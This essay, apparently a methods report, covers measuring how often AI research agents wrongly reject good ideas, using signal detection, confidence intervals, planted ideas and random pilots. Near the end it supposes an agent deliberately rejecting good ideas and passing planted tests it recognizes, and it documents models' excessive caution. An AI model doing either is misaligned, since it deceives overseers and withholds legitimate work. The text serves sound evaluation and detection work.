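A rule that uses only the form of the text is a harder baseline to beat than a random agent. Ho and colleagues sorted the proposals by length alone, with the dividing line halfway between the average lengths of the two groups. This rule accepted 63.3% of the strong proposals and 41.5% of the weak ones, a difference of 21.8 points. The average model achieved a smaller difference with either prompt, although the rule had the advantage that its dividing line was set using the labels. Testers should try a few such rules on any set of ideas, because an agent that can't beat them may be using the same clues.

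People who read the same text are the most useful baseline. For the 327 proposals that the 12 experts judged, the published percentages imply that they disagreed with the conference reviewers about 67:

| | Experts call it sound | Experts call it unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers rated it strong (119) | 69 | 50 |
| Reviewers rated it weak (208) | 17 | 191 |

The experts missed 42% of the proposals the reviewers had labeled strong and accepted 8% of those labeled weak, so their acceptance rate was 50 percentage points higher for strong proposals than for weak ones. The largest gap for any model on these proposals was 38 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt. The 12-point difference between the experts and that model could be due to chance. Still, a miss rate of around 40% is not alarming for a judge who sees only the proposal, provided the judge's false-acceptance rate is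 as low as the experts'.

The same disagreement affects the models' scores. With the standard prompt, the models missed an average of 16.5% of the proposals in this smaller set that reviewers had rated strong, but only 8.9% of those that the experts considered sound. With the strict prompt, the figures were 73.3% and 67.5%. Using labels from people who read the same text therefore roughly halves the miss rate under the standard prompt but lowers it only slightly under the strict prompt.

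The raters' votes on the sample set of 120 ideas already provide a human baseline. Most raters turned down the 20 hard known-good ideas and wanted to try the 20 hard comparison ideas, so their majority vote has a miss rate of 33% and a false-acceptance rate of 33%. An agent with the same rates performs about as well as that panel. A new panel's rates may differ somewhat, because chance affected which ideas were in each group.

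### Separating judgement from strictness

An agent that accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing can't have a large lead over random choice, however well it tells good ideas from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides a measure that is less affected by how strict the agent is.

Suppose the agent gives every idea an internal score and accepts those above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of good ideas form a bell curve, and the scores of bad ideas form another with the same width but a lower centre. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rates for both good and bad ideas but doesn't move the curves, so d′ stays the same.

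With H for the share of good ideas accepted (100% minus the miss rate) and F for the false-acceptance rate, the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the agent can't tell good ideas from bad. The second number, c, measures where the threshold lies, and is positive for a strict agent and negative for a lenient one.

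With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 97.2% of the strong proposals and 71.8% of the weak ones. With the strict prompt, it accepted 66.4% and 27.8%:

- **Standard prompt:** d′ = 1.91 − 0.58 = 1.33, and c = −1.24
- **Strict prompt:** d′ = 0.42 − (−0.59) = 1.01, and c = 0.08

The miss rate rose from 2.8% to 33.6% with the strict prompt. If d′ had stayed at 1.33 while the false-acceptance rate fell to 27.8%, the miss rate would have been about 23%. The stricter threshold accounts for about 20 of the additional 31 percentage points. The remaining 11 come from the lower d′, meaning the model separated the two groups less well.

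Other models in the benchmark show different patterns:

| Model | Standard: misses | Standard: false acceptances | Standard: d′ | Strict: misses | Strict: false acceptances | Strict: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8% | 71.8% | 1.33 | 33.6% | 27.8% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9.4% | 73.4% | 0.69 | 83.2% | 4.4% | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 98.0% | 0.46 | 23.9% | 60.7% | 0.44 |
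| Kimi-Linear-48B | 15.4% | 86.2% | −0.07 | 53.0% | 49.7% | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.4% | 35.4% | 1.04 | 100% | 0% | None |

Qwen's miss rate rose by 74 points with almost no change in d′, so nearly all of the increase came from a shift in its threshold. Llama has the lowest miss rate in the table under both prompts, although it is much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 at telling the groups apart. Kimi couldn't tell them apart under either prompt.

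GPT-5.4 rejected everything under the strict prompt, and because z(0%) is infinite, its d′ can't be calculated directly. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common adjustment that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of cases. This gives GPT-5.4 a d′ of −0.10, but the value depends only on the number of proposals in each group. An agent that rejects everything gives no information about its judgement, so the tester has to run it again with a more lenient prompt.

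*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity and strictness in 44 open models that had to decide whether using a tool made sense. Within a model family, larger models were generally more sensitive, but size didn't determine how strict they were. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, equal in size, fell on opposite sides of the neutral threshold. The Qwen3.5 results from Ho and colleagues fit the finding about sensitivity. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.08 in the version with 2 billion parameters to 0.59 in the one with 35 billion. The false-acceptance rate also rose, from 69.0% to 80.8%, which on its own would suggest worse judgement, but acceptance of strong proposals rose more, from 71.8% to 92.8%.

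Dong and colleagues also found that some apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". When they reversed the question to ask whether using the tool would be a mistake, 4 of 16 models still tended to answer no. A tester can check for this by asking the agent whether to pursue an idea in half of the runs and whether to drop it in the other half.

### What the sensitivity index can miss

The fall in d′ for Claude Opus 4.6 may come from the formula's assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide, rather than from a real loss of judgement. If the scores of weak proposals were spread about 1.3 times as widely as those of strong ones, a single pair of curves would fit the results from both prompts. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal widths in all 42 conditions of an experiment on factual questions, but in the opposite direction, which would make d′ rise as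 the threshold became stricter. That experiment used three small models, and judging research ideas may be different.

The tester needs results at several thresholds to find out how wide the curves are. The easiest way to get them is to have the agent give each idea a score from 0 to 100 as well as its usual verdict. The tester then calculates both error rates at five or six thresholds. These scores may not match the reasons for the agent's usual verdicts, so the tester should check that the accepted ideas have the highest scores.

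A higher d′ also doesn't mean better decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower d′ with the strict prompt, but its lead over random choice grew from 25 to 39 points, because its threshold with the standard prompt had been very lenient. The strict prompt rejects 31 more of every 100 strong proposals and 44 more of every 100 weak ones, so whether it is better depends on how much worse it is to lose a strong proposal than to test a weak one.

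Combined scores can hide these differences. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, a system that searches earlier papers before scoring a proposal, on 350 of their proposals. At its strictest cut-off, it had a higher macro-F1 (53.6) than the plain prompts (47.5 for the standard prompt and 44.8 for the strict one), and they describe it as modestly better. But it accepted 73.3% of the strong proposals and 66.0% of the weak ones, a gap of only 7 percentage points, while the strict prompt had a gap of 17 points on the same proposals. The difference between the two gaps may be due to chance, since there were only 103 weak proposals, but it gives no evidence that searching the literature improved the system's judgement.

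### Award-winning papers beside ordinary submissions

Guo's test of paper reviews shows how looking only at good work can mislead a tester. It includes 24 papers that won awards at leading computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026, and 24 ordinary submissions that were under review at ICLR. The models rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance) and estimated its percentile among all submissions to a leading conference. The results below leave out papers that a model recognized.

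| Model | Award papers rated 1 or 2 | Ordinary submissions rated 1 or 2 | Median percentile, award papers | Median percentile, ordinary submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 of 20 | 23 of 24 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 20 | 23 of 24 | 59 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 12 | 21 of 24 | 51 | 45 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6 of 16 | 16 of 24 | 77 | 58 |

GPT-6.1 Sol put 80% of the award papers and 96% of the ordinary submissions on the reject side, so the 80% alone doesn't show that it is especially bad at recognizing excellent work. It accepted four award papers and one ordinary paper. If awards were unrelated to its ratings, a gap at least this large in favor of the award papers would occur about 12% of the time. The two groups also had equal median ratings, which suggests that the model rated them as similar in quality.

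Gemini 4 Argon's miss rate was 38%, less than half that of GPT-6.1 Sol. It also ranked the award papers at much higher percentiles, which suggests that its lower miss rate came from better judgement as well as its more lenient threshold.

The share of ordinary submissions that a model accepts isn't a false-acceptance rate, because those submissions aren't all bad. Guo drew them equally from papers that human reviewers scored low, middle and high, so they include more high-scoring papers than a typical sample would. They also come from one conference, while the award papers come from 14 conference series. Leaving out recognized papers probably removed some of the most famous winners.

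Fine-grained scores can reveal judgement that a model's verdicts don't show. Guo used 40 papers with known ICLR decisions to measure how often a model scored a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings gave a result of 49%, which is no better than guessing. It rated almost every paper a 2, so its ratings could barely separate accepted papers from rejected ones. Its percentiles gave 66%. For Gemini 4 Argon, the results were 84% with ratings and 92% with percentiles.

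The models in the table rated complete papers. A model that undervalues a finished paper may judge the idea behind it more or less accurately, so these miss rates can't substitute for the miss rates of an agent that uses the same models.

### A new version needs a new test

A miss rate applies only to the model version tested. Guo gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 the same 183 randomly drawn submissions. The older version favored accepting 62% of them, and the newer version 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from acceptance to rejection, and none moved the other way. Chance variation between runs can't explain this, because repeating the reviews of a smaller sample changed only one verdict per version.

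The two versions agreed much more on which papers were best. On a separate set of 57 papers, their percentiles had a correlation of 0.73, although the acceptance rate fell by 44 points. An agent that switched from one version to the other could reject many more good ideas while still ranking ideas about as well.

Telling a model what share of papers to accept doesn't reliably make it accept that share. When the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of one sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Imposing a quota from outside works better. When Guo took the top 30% of papers by each version's own percentiles, the two versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 under their ordinary ratings. To compare versions, a tester can apply the same quota to each and compare the miss rates, but should also report the miss rate at the agent's normal threshold.

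### How uncertain a small test is

If an agent misses 16 of 20 good ideas, the measured rate is 80%, but another 20 ideas of the same kind might give 65% or 90%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of ideas and k = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

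[p + k²/2n ± k √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

| Result | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 12 of 60 | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| 40 of 200 | 20% | 15% to 26% |

The usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives too narrow a range here. For no misses in 30, the range is 0% to 0%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared such methods on simulated yes-or-no data. With 15 items, intervals from a closely related standard method included the true value only 72% of the time, while Wilson intervals did so 96% of the time. With 100 items, the figures were 91% and 95%.

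An agent with no misses on 30 good ideas may still have a true miss rate of about 10%. An agent with that rate would accept all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). To rule out a miss rate above 3% with similar confidence, we would need to see the agent accept about 100 good ideas in a row.

Comparing two agents takes more ideas than most testers would expect. Suppose one agent misses 10% of good ideas and another misses 20%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of ideas for each agent is about:

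n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

With 60 known-good ideas each, the chance would be only about one in three. Tools such as *evalci* (2026) do this calculation and can also account for two models finding the same items difficult. If both agents judge the same ideas and tend to miss the same ones, the tester needs fewer ideas. For example, if only the weaker agent misses 12% of the ideas and only the stronger one misses another 2%, the tester needs about 110 ideas.

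### Repeated verdicts and related ideas

Running the agent ten times on 30 ideas produces 300 verdicts, but the sample still has only 30 ideas. If an agent always rejects a particular idea, the tenth rejection adds nothing to the first. The size of an equivalent sample of independent verdicts is:

effective size = number of verdicts / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of verdicts for each idea, and ρ measures how similar those verdicts are, from 0 (no more alike than verdicts on different ideas) to 1 (always the same). With ten verdicts for each idea and ρ = 0.8, the 300 verdicts give about as much information as 37 independent ones.

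*The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 model responses to 350 prompts as if they were independent. With ρ = 0.17, they carried only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, so the published intervals should have been 2.3 times as wide. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), allowing for repeated trials under the same conditions made the intervals for individual models about four times as wide.

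Repetition is still useful if the agent often changes its mind. If it misses 20% of good ideas on average, one run on each of 30 ideas gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Ten runs per idea reduce this to 6.6 points if ρ is 0.8, but to 3.7 points if ρ is 0.17. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that, when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. A tester can run the agent three times on every idea to see how much the verdicts vary, then decide whether to add more runs or more ideas.

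Different ideas can be related too. If all 25 unpublished good ideas in the sample set came from one laboratory, an agent that disliked that laboratory's style of research might reject most of them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that when a sample has only one source, the variation between sources can't be calculated from it. Even with a handful of sources, the usual corrections underestimate the uncertainty. A sample of 30 ideas is therefore better with three from each of ten laboratories than with 15 from each of two.

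### Losses over several stages

Because losses compound, four stages that each miss 10% of the good ideas that reach them keep 0.9⁴ of the ideas, or about 66%, and lose 34%. In general, with m₁ to m₄ for the miss rates of the stages:

overall miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃)(1 − m₄)

This formula is exact if the tester measures each stage on the ideas that survived the earlier ones. If the tester gives every stage the full set of ideas, the formula also requires the stages' mistakes to be independent. They often won't be, because an unusual idea may do badly in both the novelty check and the ranking. If all four stages reject the same 10% of ideas, the overall miss rate is only 10%. If each stage rejects a different 10%, it is 40%. Sending some ideas through the whole sequence shows where the agent's miss rate falls in this range.

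The uncertainty also accumulates across stages. Even if 60 different good ideas reach each stage and six fail there, the 95% range for the overall loss is about 23% to 45%.

More stages also remove more bad ideas. If each of four independent stages accepts half of the comparison ideas it receives, only about 6% get through all four. Judging agents by overall miss rate alone would always favor removing stages, so a fair comparison between a four-stage agent and a simpler one also needs the overall share of comparison ideas that each accepts.

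### Correcting for ideas the agent recognized

Suppose recognition probes show that an agent knows 40% of the good ideas in a test. It missed 5% of those, and its miss rate over all the ideas was 20%. The miss rate on the ideas it didn't recognize follows from:

miss rate on the rest = (overall rate − share recognized × miss rate on recognized ideas) / (1 − share recognized)

= (0.20 − 0.40 × 0.05) / 0.60 = 0.30

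With 100 ideas, the agent would have missed 2 of the 40 it recognized and 18 of the other 60, or 30%. The tester should report this corrected miss rate alongside the original 20%. Its 95% interval is wide, from 20% to 43%. The tester should correct the false-acceptance rate in the same way.

If the agent rejects ideas it recognizes because they are already published, the overall miss rate will overstate how often it misses good ideas it doesn't recognize. For example, if it recognizes 40% of the ideas and misses 35% of those, an overall miss rate of 20% implies that it misses only 10% of the rest.

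The calculation doesn't show how the agent would have judged the recognized ideas if it hadn't recognized them. Those ideas tend to be better known and may be easier to judge. If they are, the agent's miss rate on the whole set would be below 30% if it recognized none of the ideas. The tester can check whether they are easier by comparing the raters' votes on the recognized and unrecognized ideas.

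Probes can also fail to detect ideas that the agent remembers. Suppose the agent knew 10 of the 60 supposedly unfamiliar ideas and missed 5% of those too. Its miss rate on the 50 ideas that were new to it would then be about 35%.

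## What a miss rate says about ideas nobody has tried

Even a corrected miss rate describes only the ideas in the test. People who run an agent want to know how many of its own good ideas it throws away. To get from one to the other, they have to accept four claims:

1. The test ideas are good, and a competent judge could have seen that they deserved a trial.
2. The agent judges them as it judges its own ideas.
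3. The good ideas in its ordinary pool are about as easy to recognize as the test ideas.
4. It therefore rejects about the same share of them.

Careful labels and the raters' votes support the claim that the test ideas are good. Disguises, recognition probes and checks for evaluation awareness support the claim that the agent judges them normally. The argument is weakest in assuming that good ideas outside the test are as easy to recognize as the ones in it, because nothing in the test shows this.

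### Which good ideas end up in a test

An idea is known to be good only after somebody has understood it, pursued it and recorded its success. An idea that missed any of these steps can't be used in a test. Backtests don't recover such ideas either. For example, Mao's label "not addressed" doesn't distinguish poor questions from ones that researchers just ignored.

This selection can make an agent look much better than it is. In a hypothetical example, a field has 200 good ideas, 120 of them conventional and 80 strange. Researchers pursue half of the conventional ideas but only 5% of the strange ones, so a historical test can include only 60 conventional ideas and 4 strange ones. If an agent rejects 10% of the conventional ideas and 70% of the strange ones, its measured miss rate is about 14%, but its miss rate on all 200 ideas is 34%.

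Some indirect evidence suggests that language models undervalue unusual ideas. Schopf and Färber gave models a research idea, related papers and a scale for rating novelty, and found that the models tended to avoid both ends of the scale, including the top rating, "highly novel and innovative". An agent that gives a very original idea a middling score may rank it below safer proposals. But a low novelty score isn't a rejection, so the study doesn't show how many unusual ideas an agent would drop.

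The rules for a fair test exclude still more strange ideas, because known-good ideas that none of the five raters would have tried don't count toward the miss rate. The tester can still look at the agent's verdicts on them. If the miss rate rises steeply from the easy group to the hard group, it is probably at least as high for ideas that every rater turned down as for the hard group.

No historical set contains ideas that human researchers could not have come up with, so the tests can't show how often an agent would miss such ideas. An agent might reject one because it resembles nothing in the training data, or accept it readily because the agent's own methods produced it. This gap matters less for agents that produce ordinary research. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes its system's six expert-validated discoveries as incremental. Known-good ideas are a reasonable match for what such a system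 produces, but the match will get worse if agents start to produce more original work.

### Why a high rate tells us more than a low one

Suppose an agent rejects 10 of 20 easy known-good ideas. For each idea, at least four of the five raters read the same text and would have run a pilot, so the agent has a fault regardless of how it handles stranger ideas. Anyone arguing that it rarely rejects its own good ideas would have to explain why it judges those more accurately than straightforward ideas from elsewhere. The agent might distrust outside ideas, which the tester can check by changing where the ideas appear to come from.

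A low miss rate is less informative because planted items may be easier to recognize than real ones. Software testing has the same problem. Security researchers compare fuzzers, which feed a program altered inputs until it crashes, by planting bugs in programs and counting how many each fuzzer finds. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in 16 test programs, but none of the 50 real bugs that people had already reported in the same software.

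The experiment's setup explains part of this difference. Most of the real bugs were hard to detect without a memory checker that the researchers didn't use, and 17 of them could appear only with different program settings. The location of the bugs is better evidence that the planted ones were easier to find. In the three programs with known real bugs, about 85% of the planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers usually reached within an hour. The researchers traced two real bugs in one of these programs and found that a fuzzer had to get through at least two more functions to reach them.

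A tool can also do well on planted bugs by using a clue that real bugs lack. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own and 655 when it had a list of constants taken from the program, because matching a constant triggered many of the planted bugs. An agent could similarly get a low miss rate by recognizing how a tester writes good ideas.

### Estimating the number of lost ideas

If we accept that the agent misses planted and real good ideas equally often, we can estimate how many it has lost. With A for the number of accepted ideas that prove good and m for the miss rate:

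good ideas that entered = A / (1 − m)

good ideas lost = A × m / (1 − m)

Suppose an agent's miss rate is 30% and 40 of the ideas it accepted prove good. Those 40 are 70% of the good ideas it considered, so it considered about 57 good ideas and rejected about 17. If the miss rate was measured on only 20 or 30 test ideas, its confidence interval is roughly 15% to 50%, which means the agent could have rejected anywhere from about 7 to 40 good ideas. The tester also has to judge the 40 accepted ideas by the same standard of success as the known-good test ideas.

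Software engineers have used this calculation since the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones it contains. The method comes from wildlife research, in which biologists tag some animals, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch.

In the report's example, a program has 80 real errors and someone adds 20 more. A debugger who doesn't know which are which finds 25 errors, including 6 of the planted ones. That is 30% of the planted errors, so the 19 real errors found are presumably about 30% of all the real ones, which gives an estimate of 63. If 5 of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been 80, the true number, and with 4 it would have been 105. One planted error more or fewer among the 25 changes the estimate by about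 20.

The report also warns that some errors are easier to find than others. If the debugger can find only easy errors, the calculation estimates the number of easy errors, not the total. One remedy is to sort the errors by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group.

A tester can do the same with ideas. Raters who don't know the outcomes read the 40 accepted ideas that proved good and sort them into easy, medium and hard, using the same votes as for the test ideas. In this invented example, the agent missed 18 of 60 known-good ideas, or 30%, with 20 ideas in each group:

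| Group | Miss rate in the test | Successes, mostly easy | Estimated losses | Successes, many hard | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 24 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Medium | 25% | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Hard | 60% | 4 | 6 | 18 | 27 |
| All | 30% | 40 | 11 | 40 | 32 |

With the groups, the estimate is 11 if most of the agent's successes were easy to recognize and 32 if many were hard to recognize. Without the groups, it is 17 in both cases.

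The grouped estimate fails when the agent accepts no hard ideas, because the formula then gives zero hard losses even though the agent may have had hard ideas and rejected them all. In an example from the Air Force report, 200 of 2,000 errors are hard, the debugger finds none of those 200, and the method gives no estimate for that group. The simple formula can still give the right total if the planted errors have the same mix of difficulty as the real ones. A tester could likewise plant ideas with the same mix of difficulty as the real good ideas, but usually doesn't know that mix.

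### Piloting a random sample of rejected ideas

A tester who pilots a random sample of the ideas the agent rejected doesn't have to assume that planted ideas resemble real ones. Suppose the agent rejected 1,000 ideas, and one of the 50 sampled succeeds. This suggests that the agent rejected about 20 good ideas, but the exact 95% interval runs from 1 to just over 100. Even if none of the 50 had succeeded, there could still be about 70 good ideas among the 1,000. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns of the same problem in document searches, where a small sample of the discarded documents may contain nothing relevant and make an incomplete search look perfect.

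The sample has to be random. *CodeScientist* used a hand-picked sample, the first 50 ideas that seemed practical, different from one another and free of obvious flaws. This saved money, but as the paper acknowledges, such a sample can't show what share of all the system's ideas would have led to discoveries.

Lawyers routinely sample the documents that a search has rejected. The parties to a lawsuit often have to hand over relevant documents, and software may exclude most of a large collection before anyone reads it. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the United States District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the party producing documents to draw random samples of 500 it had marked relevant, 500 its human reviewers had rejected and 2,000 the software had excluded. An expert on the case was then to read all 3,000 without knowing which group each came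 from.

The results give an estimate of recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found, which is 100% minus the miss rate. With invented numbers, the calculation could be:

| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 50,000 | 450 of 500 | 45,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 20,000 | 25 of 500 | 1,000 |
| Excluded by software | 400,000 | 50 of 2,000 | 10,000 |

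The search found 45,000 of about 56,000 relevant documents, so recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. Only 2.5% of the excluded documents are relevant, but so many were excluded that this amounts to about 11,000 missed documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this proportion elusion. Similarly, if 2% of 1,000 rejected research ideas are good and the agent also accepted 40 good ones, its miss rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%. With the interval of 1 to just over 100 lost ideas, the miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to more than 70%.

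Larger samples help, but testing an idea takes far more resources than reviewing a document. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), even a sample of 2,400 documents gives only a coarse estimate of recall, which may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. Running 2,400 pilots at 20 GPU hours each would take 48,000 GPU hours, more than twice what the whole DeepScientist project used.

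Under the court's order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate search, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important and contain anything new. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (Roitblat, 2022) uses modelling and two sets of documents to argue that missed documents are unlikely to cover topics absent from those already found, even when recall is only moderate.

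We can't assume the same for research ideas, because a rejected idea may be the only one of its kind, whereas many emails may record one fact. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that a thousand ideas from an agent may each seem novel compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. The tester should therefore count the different mechanisms among the good ideas the agent rejected. Rejecting one idea that would have opened a new line of work may do far more harm than rejecting 17 variants of a method the agent also accepted.

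### Checking one estimate against the other

Random pilots use the agent's real ideas but produce an imprecise estimate of the miss rate. Planted ideas produce a more precise estimate, but it may not apply to real ideas. Each method can reveal errors in the other.

Suppose results from the planted ideas suggest that the agent rejected between 7 and 40 good ideas, and the tester then pilots a random 50 of the agent's 1,000 rejections. Six successes would suggest that the agent rejected about 120 good ideas, with an interval of roughly 45 to 240. That whole interval is above the range from the planted ideas, so the planted ideas were probably easier to recognize than the real ones. No successes would be much less informative, because even if the agent had rejected 40 good ideas, a random 50 rejections would include none of them about 13% of the time. With 100 pilots, this falls to about 1.5%.

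If the estimate of losses from the random sample is far lower than the estimate from the planted ideas, the agent may be treating planted ideas more harshly than its own. The pilots may also be missing good ideas, as when coding errors ended many of DeepScientist's trials. The tester can check the pilots by adding known-good ideas to the sample and, following the court's practice, not telling the assessor where each item came from. If the pilots succeed for only half of these, the estimate from one success among 50 rejected ideas rises from 20 losses to about 40.

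### Misjudgement, caution and deliberate rejection

Two agents with the same miss rate may need different remedies. An agent can misjudge a good idea, demand too much certainty before accepting it, or judge it to be good but reject it anyway to keep it from being pursued.

A model can reason soundly about an idea and still misjudge it. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) traces such errors in novelty verdicts to a tendency to call ideas "medium novel". The researchers extracted a verdict from the model's internal activity during reasoning and used it to guide the final answer. This improved performance by 22.3% over strong baselines, so the models' internal activity apparently contained useful information that their ordinary verdicts didn't reflect.

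Sometimes the agent lacks the evidence it needs to judge an idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that a judge who reads only the final text of an idea can't tell whether anyone checked its claims against the literature. Such a judge may penalize an idea that cites earlier work and reward one that hides it. Giving the judge access to the literature could help, but telling it to be more lenient would not.

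If a more lenient prompt lowers the miss rate and leaves the sensitivity index d′ about the same, the main problem was probably excessive caution. That was mostly the problem when Ho and colleagues used their strict prompt.

Deliberate rejection is harder to detect. Misjudgement and caution are common and can also produce a high miss rate, so a high rate isn't evidence that an agent is rejecting ideas on purpose. A low rate is only weak evidence against it, because an agent that rejects certain ideas on purpose could accept every planted idea it recognizes as a test and keep rejecting others in normal use. Disguising the planted ideas better makes this more difficult, but the tester can't be sure that the disguise worked.

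Random pilots suit this problem better because they examine decisions the agent has already made about real ideas. The tester should draw the sample after the agent has finished, and people or a separate system should run the pilots, since an agent that deliberately rejected an idea could also implement it badly. Random pilots can still easily miss a few targeted rejections. If an agent has deliberately rejected five good ideas among 1,000, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them only about 23% of the time.

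### Setting an acceptable miss rate

An agent can easily achieve a miss rate of zero by piloting every idea, but this is rarely worth the cost. The right miss rate depends on how much a pilot costs, how much a success is worth, and how well the agent tells good ideas from bad ones.

Existing systems give a rough idea of how much testing a success takes. The trials by Weng and colleagues took about 18 GPU hours each, or roughly 950 per success. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* had a more modest goal and found one successful idea among about ten.

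Suppose a pool contains 50 good ideas and 1,000 bad ones, and a pilot takes 20 GPU hours. The tester has measured both error rates at several thresholds. The net gain is the value of the successes, measured in GPU hours, minus the cost of the pilots:

| Miss rate | False-acceptance rate | Pilots | Cost of each extra success | Net gain if a success is worth 400 hours | Net gain if it is worth 1,000 hours |
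|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 125 | 100 hours | 7,500 | 22,500 |
| 30% | 20% | 235 | 220 hours | 9,300 | 30,300 |
| 20% | 35% | 390 | 620 hours | 8,200 | 32,200 |
| 10% | 55% | 595 | 820 hours | 6,100 | 33,100 |
| 0% | 100% | 1,050 | 1,820 hours | −1,000 | 29,000 |

Lowering the miss rate from 30% to 20% finds five more good ideas but requires 155 more pilots. These take 3,100 hours, or 620 hours for each extra good idea. If a good idea is worth 400 hours, the laboratory should accept a miss rate of 30%. If it is worth 1,000 hours, a rate of 10% is better, although the agent will then run more than twice as many pilots.

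This calculation assumes that a pilot always detects a good idea. If pilots detect only half of the good ideas, each extra success takes twice as many pilots, and screening should be stricter until the pilots improve. A better judge would also change the table, because it could lower the miss rate without accepting as many bad ideas.

The value of a success is usually the least certain number, because a few ideas may be worth far more than the rest. If one success in 50 is worth 20,000 hours and the others are worth 400 each, the average is about 790 hours, and the best rate in the table becomes 20%. But this assumes that the agent misses exceptional ideas no more often than ordinary ones. If the exceptional ideas are also the strange ones, the agent may still reject them at a slightly lower threshold, and the laboratory may do better by spending part of its budget on random pilots of rejected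 ideas.
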